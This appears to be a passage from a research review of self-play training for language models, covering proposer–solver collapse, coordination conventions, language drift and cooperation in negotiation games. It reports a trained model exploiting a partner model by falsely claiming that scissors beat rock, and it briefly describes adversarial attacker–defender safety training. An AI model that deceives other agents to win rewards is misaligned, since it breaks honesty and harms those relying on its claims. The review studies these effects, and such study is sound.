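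The table doesn't show whether the rating prevents the failure it was meant to fix. Kuba and colleagues describe the Python answers in connection with an OpenAssistant reward model, but the runs in the table used Skywork-Reward-V2, which they found much more reliable. With the OpenAssistant model, higher rewards had not led to better AlpacaEval scores for any method. The better reward model may have helped as much as the rating. Training with the OpenAssistant model, with and without the rating, would help settle this.

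The rating's seven criteria also don't cover whether a task is possible, so a clearly worded impossible request can earn most of the points. The paper prints three of the proposer's instructions: a question after 500 iterations about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ, a request after 1,000 for a working submarine that uses one 12-litre scuba tank, and a request after 1,500 for a new programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The solver answered the submarine request with a "hypothetical" design. A later abstract of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, on the ICLR 2026 website, also claims gains in mathematics and coding, where answers are easier to check.

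Safety training can take the same zero-sum form, with an attacker that tries to provoke harmful answers and a defender that tries to avoid giving them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets*, trained the two together and found more varied attacks than when an attacker trained against a fixed defender. A likely reason is that an attacker can keep earning reward by repeating one successful attack against a fixed defender, whereas a defender that learns will eventually resist it. The attacker could still be moving from one narrow type of attack to the next, which would also increase variety overall.

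### When the majority vote is the answer key

Huang and colleagues trained models of several sizes with R-Zero, and all of them improved at first and then got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. For that model, they also compared the standard system, which trains the proposer and solver as separate models, with a version in which the two share weights. Before this training, the model averaged 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks.

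| Round | Separate models: maths score | Correct labels | Shared weights: maths score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

By the third round, more than half of the answers the solver trained on were wrong. The version with shared weights had less accurate labels in every round, and its performance declined from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. When Li and colleagues continued R-Zero to a fifth round, nearly all of the gain disappeared.

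The exact share of correct labels depends on the judge. The table uses Gemini's answers as the reference for separate models. In another test, with GPT-4o's answers as the reference, the share fell from 79 to 69 to 63 per cent over three rounds. The decline was steep with both judges, but both can make mathematical errors, and an ambiguous question has no single right answer.

The same uncertainty affects the evidence that the questions got harder. The solver from the first round agreed with GPT-4o on 59 per cent of first-round questions and 47 per cent of third-round ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the proposer raised the difficulty, but a growing share of badly posed questions would produce the same drop.

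Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, because models of different sizes started to decline at different levels of label accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 70.6 per cent of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the figure was 48.8 per cent. They instead suspect a more general loss of variety from training on self-generated data.

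This argument is weaker than it looks, because those percentages describe the labels at each model's peak, and performance declined in the following round. If the figures for each round describe the data the solver trained on in that round, the smaller model declined on labels that were 53.4 per cent correct and the larger one on labels that were 42.2 per cent correct. The gap is then about 11 points instead of 22, and a larger model may tolerate more noise. A better test would keep R-Zero's questions but replace the majority vote with answers from a stronger model. If performance still fell, the labels could not be the main cause.

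Training a model on its own answers doesn't always make those answers less accurate. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) tested a related method on a pool of existing unlabelled questions, with no proposer making them harder, and the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds. The method also uses some questions with known answers, so the missing proposer isn't its only difference from R-Zero, but the result suggests that the changing supply of questions is part of the problem.

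### Many wordings, one skill

Some proposers collapse even when every answer is checked correctly, so collapse does not require wrong labels. A student project at Stanford, *CS224R Final Report*, trained a proposer to choose problems for Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, with a simple program checking the solutions. The proposer's choices narrowed to a single hard difficulty, and the solver averaged 40.5 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for ordinary training without a learned proposer. This is only one course project, and its bonus for variety was weak.

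To discourage repetitive wording, R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by how many word sequences they share and reduces each question's reward in proportion to the size of its group. In a batch of 128, a question in a group of 32 loses 0.25, and one with unique wording loses less than 0.01. A proposer can therefore avoid nearly all the penalty by asking for the same calculation in 128 different settings, which would explain the hidden repetition that Li and colleagues found.

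The crude penalty still helped. Removing it lowered the peak average on mathematics from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the filter that keeps only questions with three to seven matching answers lowered the mathematics score less, to 47.4, but it lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. The untrained model scored 26.3 on those tests, so nearly all of the gain outside mathematics disappeared without the filter.

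### Falling entropy in Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (2025) gets the right answers by running code instead of taking a majority vote. One model both writes the programming tasks and solves them, and it aims to write tasks it can learn from.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, an analysis from October 2025, reran this system on two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tracked their entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are:

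$$H = -\,\text{average of } \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where the average runs over the tokens the model generates. A model that chooses evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the first 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.20. Entropy fell during training in both models, and the solver's stayed below the proposer's throughout.

Entropy fell more slowly when the researchers froze the proposer in the smaller model, so that only the solver's attempts changed the weights. They suggest that updates from two roles put twice the pressure on the same weights. Another possible explanation is that a frozen proposer keeps writing tasks about as varied as at the start, which keeps the solver's answers varied too. Giving the solver twice as many updates with a frozen proposer would help separate these explanations.

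A model's entropy also falls when it becomes confident in right answers, so lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean collapse. To see whether anything had been lost, the researchers gave the trained and original models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts and the original models did better with many, though the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, training made likely solutions more likely and rare ones rarer. The proposer also kept writing harder tasks during training, even as entropy fell.

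The same analysis tested R-Zero's reward, which targets a solve rate of one half, in Absolute Zero. The reward had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2 per cent. The choice of target solve rate may matter less than control over what enters the training data, which fits the finding in *Survive or Collapse* that no reward design prevented collapse without a filter.

Getting correct answers by running code did not by itself lead to higher scores. Huang and colleagues ran both systems on Qwen3-4B-Base, and the mathematics average rose from 42.6 to 46.4 with Absolute Zero and to 49.9 with R-Zero. But R-Zero trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, and the comparison stops at three rounds, just before R-Zero's decline. On general reasoning tests with a different model, OctoThinker-3B, Absolute Zero scored 16.0 and R-Zero 11.1.

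### Questions drawn from documents

Code can check only certain kinds of task. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its answers from a set of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a document, writes a question and finds the answer in the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The two roles share weights, but the proposer has information the solver lacks, and each new document pushes the proposer towards a new subject.

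The proposer's reward again peaks at a solve rate of one half. If the solver answers a question eight times and $V$ is the variance of its results (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the reward is

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(V-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

A question earns 1 if four of eight answers are right, 0.82 if two are, 0.37 if one is and 0.04 if none are. A question that the program can't parse earns −0.1.

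This formula handles most impossible questions well, but not multiple-choice ones. Suppose a question with four options concerns a detail nobody could work out without the document, such as the attendance at a particular meeting. A solver that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, and the average reward over many such questions is 0.68. The proposer is prompted to write questions that are solvable without the document, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The answer can also be wrong, because the model being trained is the one that extracts it from the text.

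Even so, SPICE raised the average score on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks for all four models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Base | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 20.5 | 32.4 |

It also outperformed R-Zero and Absolute Zero on every model when Liu and colleagues reran those methods. They report that without documents, the model improved less and the proposer stopped keeping pace with the solver.

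They also tested saved versions of each role against a fixed version of the other. Between steps 200 and 640, the fixed solver's success rate on new questions fell from 55 to 35 per cent, while newer solvers' success rate on the fixed proposer's questions rose from 55 to 85 per cent. The fall could come from worse questions as well as harder ones, but the rise shows that the solver learned. When they froze the proposer, the solver improved more slowly. Freezing may preserve variety, as in Absolute Zero, but it also stops the questions from adapting to the solver.

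### Later tests of outside information

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, extend the approach from questions to small interactive programs, such as games and simulated tools. The proposer writes the program, including the code that scores the solver, and a hint that must not reveal the answer. Part of its reward is the difference that the hint makes:

$$r = \text{average return with the hint} - \text{average return without it}$$

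The difference is 0 if the solver always wins or always loses a game, with or without the hint. In a sound-tuning task from the paper, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. Using this difference addresses the guessing problem in SPICE, because a hint can't help the solver predict a coin toss. But a large difference may only mean that the hint gave too much away. In another task, the hint gave the solver the required pattern almost directly, and the average return rose from 0 to 1.

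The training reward gives the hint a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on the solver's win rate and is awarded in full when that rate is between 40 and 60 per cent, so a coin-toss game would still earn 0.6 out of a possible 1. Combining the two parts does reduce the reward for some tricks, since a game that the solver never wins without the hint earns little from the win-rate part.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system one or two at a time, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning.

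| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without documents | 53.5 |
| Without a memory of past programs | 53.2 |
| Without training the proposer, and without the memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of programs written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

Documents greatly increased variety. The full system produced 68 effectively distinct programs per 100, while the version without documents produced 4. Late in training, the version without documents wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Its score of 53.5 understates the problem because Liu and colleagues report each version's best checkpoint. The versions without documents or memory peaked at around step 111 of 400 and could later fall below the untrained model.

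Variety alone did not improve the solver, however. The version with an untrained proposer and no memory produced 70 distinct programs per 100, slightly more than the full system, but its solver scored almost ten points lower than before training. The programs covered many subjects, but nothing adjusted their difficulty to the solver.

SPADE supports SPICE's finding about documents, but the two papers share a lead author, so it isn't an independent replication. Liu and colleagues cite separate work by Ivison (2026), in which a proposer without outside material collapsed onto a few nearly identical programs and learned to exploit diversity rewards. Ivison, too, found that conditioning on documents delayed the problem longest. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) takes a related approach, adding human-written examples and a medium-difficulty filter to R-Zero.

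Some systems keep improving for longer than others. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver that can both use a search engine. Both improved substantially in the first phase, but later rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains a vision model on images drawn by generated code. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7 per cent to 54.1 after three rounds, and the model was still improving after five.

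## What do agents settle on when their interests partly or fully agree?

Players who share one score have no reason to make each other fail, whereas a proposer may have reason to make a solver fail. Self-play usually teaches players with a shared score to do well together, but they may settle on one of several equally good solutions while a newcomer expects another. If the players' interests agree only in part, self-play can also settle on an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached.

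### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) illustrates the problem of many solutions with a game for two strangers. Each pulls one of ten levers without knowing which the other will pull. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two copies of an agent in self-play soon lean towards one of the nine 1.0 levers, perhaps the fourth. Pulling that lever is then the best response, and the pair earns 1.0 every time. Another training run may settle on the seventh, so agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever would work much better with a partner the agent has not trained with, because it is the only lever that differs from the rest, but a method that maximizes self-play score will never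 choose it.

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent maximises:

$$\text{self-play: } \max_\pi J(\pi^1,\pi^2) \qquad\qquad \text{other-play: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))$$

$J$ is the average score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine 1.0 levers. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now has a partner who may pull any of the nine, so it earns 1/9. If the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$, its expected score is

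$$V(p) = 0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

The expected score $V$ is 0.9 for an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever and 0.11 for one that never does. In experiments with 30 random seeds, other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and still matched when paired with independently trained partners. Training could in principle go wrong, though, because $V$ falls as $p$, the probability of pulling the 0.9 lever, rises from 0 to about 0.11. An agent that starts below that point can raise its score by giving the lever up.

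Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer cannot do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the levers have no labels. If the levers were numbered, two people might both choose number one. Language models read names and numbers in their prompts, so separately trained models might also make the same choice because of habits they share from pretraining.

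### Private conventions in Hanabi

The full version of Hanabi has five colours and five ranks, and a perfect game scores 25. Swapping the colours doesn't meaningfully change the game, so Hu and colleagues used colour swaps as the relabellings. In every training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so when one player hints at red, the other may see a hint about blue. A convention such as "red means play your first card" then stops working, and training doesn't reinforce it.

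Each of four methods produced 12 agents, from four network designs with three random seeds per design. The basic method, SAD, is a form of self-play for Hanabi. In the auxiliary task, the network predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown.

| Method | Average score with itself | Average score with the other 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
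| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, while the scores with other agents range from 2.5 to 22. The private conventions therefore gave the SAD agents no advantage in self-play. In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card".

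The auxiliary task helped more than other-play, even though it uses no information about symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. Other-play removes only conventions that depend on a particular colour. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works no matter how the program shuffles the colours.

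The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead train policies at successive levels, each learning to respond to the level below rather than to itself, which gives two copies less opportunity to agree on something arbitrary. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea without success, as independent agents scored at most 2.5 together. Cui and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels simultaneously.

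Hu and colleagues also tested their best agent with 20 members of a board game club. Each person played one game with it and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with Hu and colleagues' agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent scored much lower with people than with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, with which it had averaged 21 points.

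Yuan and colleagues report only self-play scores for MARSHAL's Hanabi agents, so private signals may also explain part of the agents' improvement. Swapping the names of the game's two colours in one player's prompt would be a simple way to check.

### Drifting away from human language

Agents that communicate in words can also develop private conventions, as researchers noticed well before current language models. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that they valued differently. They trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues and then to earn more points by negotiating with a second network. They kept the second network fixed because updating both led the pair away from human language. They also trained on the human dialogues for one update after every four updates on reward.

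These precautions kept the language usable, but the network still adapted to the imitation model it had trained with. Against that model, it scored an average of 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for an untrained copy. Against people, it scored 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the untrained copy. It scored slightly higher than the copy when talks with people ended in a deal, but only 67 per cent of its talks did, compared with 77 per cent of the copy's.

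*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the change in language more directly. One network translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. After training both on human translations, the researchers trained them together, rewarding the first network when the second assigned a high probability to the correct German sentence. The scores below use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

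| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with rewards for fluent English and for matching a picture | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Joint training improved the German but made the intermediate English much worse. Training only the second network achieved about three quarters of the improvement without any drift. In the last row, the extra rewards preserved the English and also led to better German, so drift was not necessary for success in this task. However, the extra rewards added new information from image captions and pictures, which may explain part of the gain.

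### Language drift without a partner

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether reinforcement learning can change a model's language when it has nobody to talk to. They study a single model that writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if its final answer is correct. They define drift as the average divergence between human language $P$ and the model $\pi$:

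$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. They prove three theorems. The first is that training on the reward alone allows unlimited drift, because nothing in the reward depends on the reasoning text. According to the second, imitating a fixed dataset keeps drift below some finite limit, though the limit may be large. The third theorem concerns the cost of preventing drift: for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher expected reward.

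The definition covers much more than unreadable text. The divergence grows without limit as the model stops producing any one of the texts a person might write. A model that always gave the same clear English solution would therefore count as having drifted extremely far, as would one that wrote gibberish.

This affects what the third theorem means in practice. Suppose that people answer a certain question correctly 90 per cent of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. A model that keeps their reasoning unchanged but answers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has a drift of 0.37. Raising its accuracy to 99.9999 per cent with the same reasoning increases the drift to 1.06. Sullivan and Koller accept that the change can happen entirely in the answers, but they still count it as language drift because old reasoning that leads to new answers must have taken on a new meaning.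 But a model could also find better reasoning and write it in plain English, so the theorem doesn't show that high reward requires strange language, nor does it show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit on drift.

Their experiments compare reinforcement learning with imitation of human solutions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained three small models five times with each method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and asked other models to guess the final answer from the partial reasoning alone, without the question. They then repeated the test with sibling runs (same model and method, different random seeds) as readers.

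| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation | Readability gap, other models | Readability gap, sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The gap is the area between the two methods' readability curves. A negative gap means readers followed the reasoning less well after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Llama and Gemma runs from different seeds were harder for one another to follow, while Qwen runs were easier. Sullivan and Koller argue that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. With three models and one dataset, other differences between the models could also explain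 the pattern.

The negative gaps for sibling runs could mean that reinforcement learning drove the runs apart, or only that it didn't bring them together the way imitation did. The imitation runs all copied the same human solutions, so they shared a style that made them easy for one another to read. Weak models may also write reasoning too muddled for anyone to predict the answer, but the gaps remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so a difference in skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The clearest sign of a private language would be if a run could follow its own reasoning much better than its siblings could follow it.

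None of these models had to make itself understood, so the experiment is weak evidence about conventions between agents. It suggests that separately trained models can come to write differently even without a partner, which might make it harder for agents to cooperate through text. A training partner could limit this drift, because messages it can't understand earn no reward. But the two could also drift together, as Lee and colleagues' translators did.

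### Can models agree on new terms as they go?

Private conventions would do less harm if agents could notice a misunderstanding and agree on a new usage. People do something like this in conversation. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) tested it with a game in which a speaker describes one of four everyday objects without naming it, and a listener has to identify it. Each object comes up six times. Over the game, people's descriptions become shorter and more consistent, and the listener makes fewer mistakes. A person might start with "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into" and later use only a few of those words. The human baseline excludes the 35.5 per cent of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they had misunderstood the instructions.

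Standard language models did not show this pattern. Hua and colleagues then trained open models on about 21,000 pairs of examples from television scripts, in which characters mention something at length and later refer to it more briefly. After this training, the models shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent during a game, and the messages became easier for the listener to understand.

This is consistent with the findings on Hanabi and translation. In the reference game, a convention arises during one conversation, and both participants can see where it came from. In self-play, reward builds a convention into the weights over many games, and a new partner has no record of how it arose. A model could therefore be poor at forming conventions in conversation and still acquire them through self-play. Such a model would also have trouble replacing a private convention when a partner misunderstands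 it.

### Negotiating with oneself

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the negotiation game with a much stronger model, GPT-3.5, and varied how closely the players' interests aligned. Each player's reward is $X + \lambda Y$, where $X$ is the value of the player's own items and $Y$ is the value of the other player's. The game is fully cooperative with $\lambda = 1$ and zero-sum with $\lambda = -1$. With $\lambda = 0$, players care only about their own items, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores.

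| Reward | Partner | Score before training | Best score reported | Deals before | Deals after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own items | Itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Own items | People | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Shared total | Itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Shared total | People | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Unlike the 2017 network, this model improved in games with people as well as with itself, and its language stayed understandable. Most of the gain came from learning to complete the game, since before training the model often invented items or submitted proposals that didn't match. In games with people that ended in a deal, scores under the own-items reward did not rise with further training. Liao and colleagues also suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself.

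This may have already begun in the cooperative games. The model's score with people peaked before the tenth round. By the end, it reached a deal with people in only 64 per cent of games, and since the best possible average is about 15 points, its score was probably below 10. It still reached a deal with itself in 91 per cent of games. Some games with people failed because they didn't read the model's long messages to the end.

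The zero-sum version did worst, even though self-play has its strongest theoretical guarantees in zero-sum games. The model learned to reach agreements with itself, but it did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to reach them with people.

### Why mutual defection is stable

Greed has a natural limit in that negotiation, because a player who demands too much ends up with nothing. Other games remove this limit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on three of them, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs per round:

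| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting is the best response to either choice. Repetition makes cooperation possible, because a partner can punish defection later. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, and one who always defects earns 14. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have little reason to change, except to defect in the last round if they know it is the last. Two players who always defect earn 10 points each, but this outcome is also stable because neither can gain by changing alone.

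Ordinary self-play tends to find the worse outcome because of where it starts. Suppose the partner initially cooperates with probability $q$, regardless of what the player did before. Defecting earns $5q + (1-q) = 1+4q$ and cooperating earns $3q$, so defecting is always better by $1+q$. Training therefore makes defection more likely, and since both players share the same weights, both start to defect.

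A partner can reverse this by reciprocating, but only if it reciprocates strongly. If a player and its partner each cooperate half the time, defecting gains the player 1.5 points now. The partner's cooperation in the next round gives the player 3.5 more points, or 3.15 if later rewards count for a tenth less. Counting only that next round, cooperating is better for the player if it makes the partner at least 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Models that merely tend to cooperate don't meet this condition.

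Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by self-play with a form of GRPO. They called the two actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game from their training data. Every model converged to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models initially earned higher rewards than two defectors would, but training lowered those rewards. This drop in the agents' own training reward makes defection easier to spot than the other failures described so far.

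The most complex of the three games, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins per round. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then simultaneously ask for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share proportional to their request. If the player with the lower value always asks for none, each player averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points. Asking for more never reduces a player's own share, so asking for all ten is again the best choice in a single round. The trained models honestly told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins.

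Training against a fixed partner produced worse behaviour. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

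### Training for reciprocity

One remedy is to reward each agent for the total of both players' points. This led to nearly perfect cooperation in Trust-and-Split, but the resulting agents kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which changes how much credit an action gets:

$$C_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k$$

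$A_t$ is the learner's advantage in round $t$, $B_t$ is the partner's, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of older rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training.

The sum measures how well things have gone for the learner so far. Suppose that $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and that defecting now has an advantage of +1 for the learner and −3 for the partner. If the learner's advantage in the only previous round was +2, the new term is −2.43 and the total credit is −1.43, so defecting becomes less likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the total credit is +3.43, so defecting becomes more likely. The agent thus learns to treat its partner well when the game has gone well and to retaliate when it hasn't.

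The average scores per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

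Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less than full cooperation would have given them, but they were much harder to exploit. When the researchers froze these agents and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against them, it learned to cooperate. Without the term that Advantage Alignment adds, every run converged to greedy play, even when the agents also practised against their own earlier versions.

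The score of 41.6 is an average over eight runs, two of which ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The two greedy runs also developed a numerical mismatch between the software that generated text and the software that trained the model, and their outputs stopped following the required format. The greedy play may therefore have had an at least partly technical cause.

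Piche and colleagues paired each agent with a copy from the same run, so the score of 41.6 doesn't show how well independently trained Advantage Alignment agents would cooperate. Their results with the summed-reward agents are more encouraging, because those partners were trained separately. The Advantage Alignment agents took advantage of these partners a little, earning 44.9 points to the partners' 37.1.

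The method also needs both players' rewards during training, which may be unavailable when the partner belongs to another organisation. It is sensitive to $\beta$ as well. When $\beta$ is too large, agents can increase the new term by making their own results worse, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Piche and colleagues had success only with Qwen2.5 models. When they tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down into malformed text after about 400 steps.

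## How can one tell that a self-play run has collapsed?

The easiest number to record in self-play is the model's win rate against a recent version of itself. Liu and colleagues report win rates between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent for SPIRAL, which are consistent with progress, cycling or stagnation. If the model was steadily gaining skill, these small margins would compound, and by step 400 it would win about 84 per cent of its games against the untrained model. If it was cycling through strategies, the same margins could leave it back where it started. If it had stopped learning by step 384, its true win rate there would be 50 per cent, and distinguishing that from the measured 50.9 would take about 12,000 games.

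### Playing every checkpoint against every other

A round robin among saved checkpoints can help distinguish progress from cycling. If the model is making progress, later checkpoints beat all the earlier ones, usually by wider margins when they are further apart in training. If it is cycling, some late checkpoint loses to a much earlier one.

Playing ten checkpoints against each other takes 18,000 games, with 400 games for each of the 45 pairings. This gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points per pairing. That is a lot of games compared with the 51,200 samples in SPIRAL's whole training run, though evaluation games need no weight updates. Playing only the final checkpoint against the other nine takes 3,600 games. This still shows whether the model has lost the ability to beat an earlier version, but it misses cycles among the earlier checkpoints.

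Evenly spaced checkpoints can also hide a cycle. When a model learned rock-paper-scissors in small steps, it took about 37 updates to cycle through the three moves. Checkpoints saved every 37 updates would all favour the same move and tie with one another, so the matrix would show no cycle. Uneven gaps avoid this problem.

Even a full round robin doesn't test strategies that no checkpoint uses. A single run may also be unusual, so Ding compared rating curves from five training runs. The detailed matrix of badminton results covers only one of them.

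### Why a rating can hide a cycle

Researchers often reduce a matrix of results to one Elo rating per player. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, Elo predicts that $i$ wins with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

The invented results below are percentages of games won by the checkpoint in each row.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Elo rating |
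|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 80 | 20 | 1,500 |
| B | 20 | | 80 | 1,500 |
| C | 80 | 20 | | 1,500 |

Each of the three checkpoints wins half its games overall, so they all get the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts a 50 per cent win rate in every match, which is wrong by 30 percentage points each time.

Nash averaging treats the choice of checkpoint as a game. Two players each pick a checkpoint in secret, and each player's payoff is the share of games their checkpoint wins minus the share it loses. The method finds the equilibrium mixture of this game and scores each checkpoint by its average payoff against that mixture. Here the mixture gives each checkpoint a third of the weight, and all three score zero.

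Another method, α-Rank, models a population in which everyone uses the same checkpoint until a newcomer introduces a better one that replaces it. It ranks checkpoints by the share of time each one dominates in the long run. In this example, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B, so each dominates a third of the time. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists α-Rank as an alternative for games whose equilibria are too hard to compute, but the equilibrium is easy to compute for a small table of two-player results.

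You can't see the cycle in the final scores from either alternative, because three identical checkpoints would get the same scores. You can see it in the matrix, where the result is 80 per cent but Elo predicts 50 per cent.

The methods give different answers when the cycle is uneven. In the earlier example of three successive versions, V3 had the highest average payoff, but the equilibrium mixture gives V1 and V3 40 per cent of the weight each and V2 20 per cent, which means the oldest version is still as useful as the newest.

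They also differ when some checkpoints are nearly identical, which is common late in a run. Adding a second copy of A to the table above gives C two opponents it usually beats and B two it usually loses to. Elo then puts C 53 points above A and B 53 points below A, although no checkpoint plays differently. Nash averaging still scores every checkpoint at zero. The copy does affect α-Rank. If better newcomers always take over, C's share of the time rises to 40 per cent, and the other three checkpoints get 20 per cent each.

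### Outside opponents, separate runs and people

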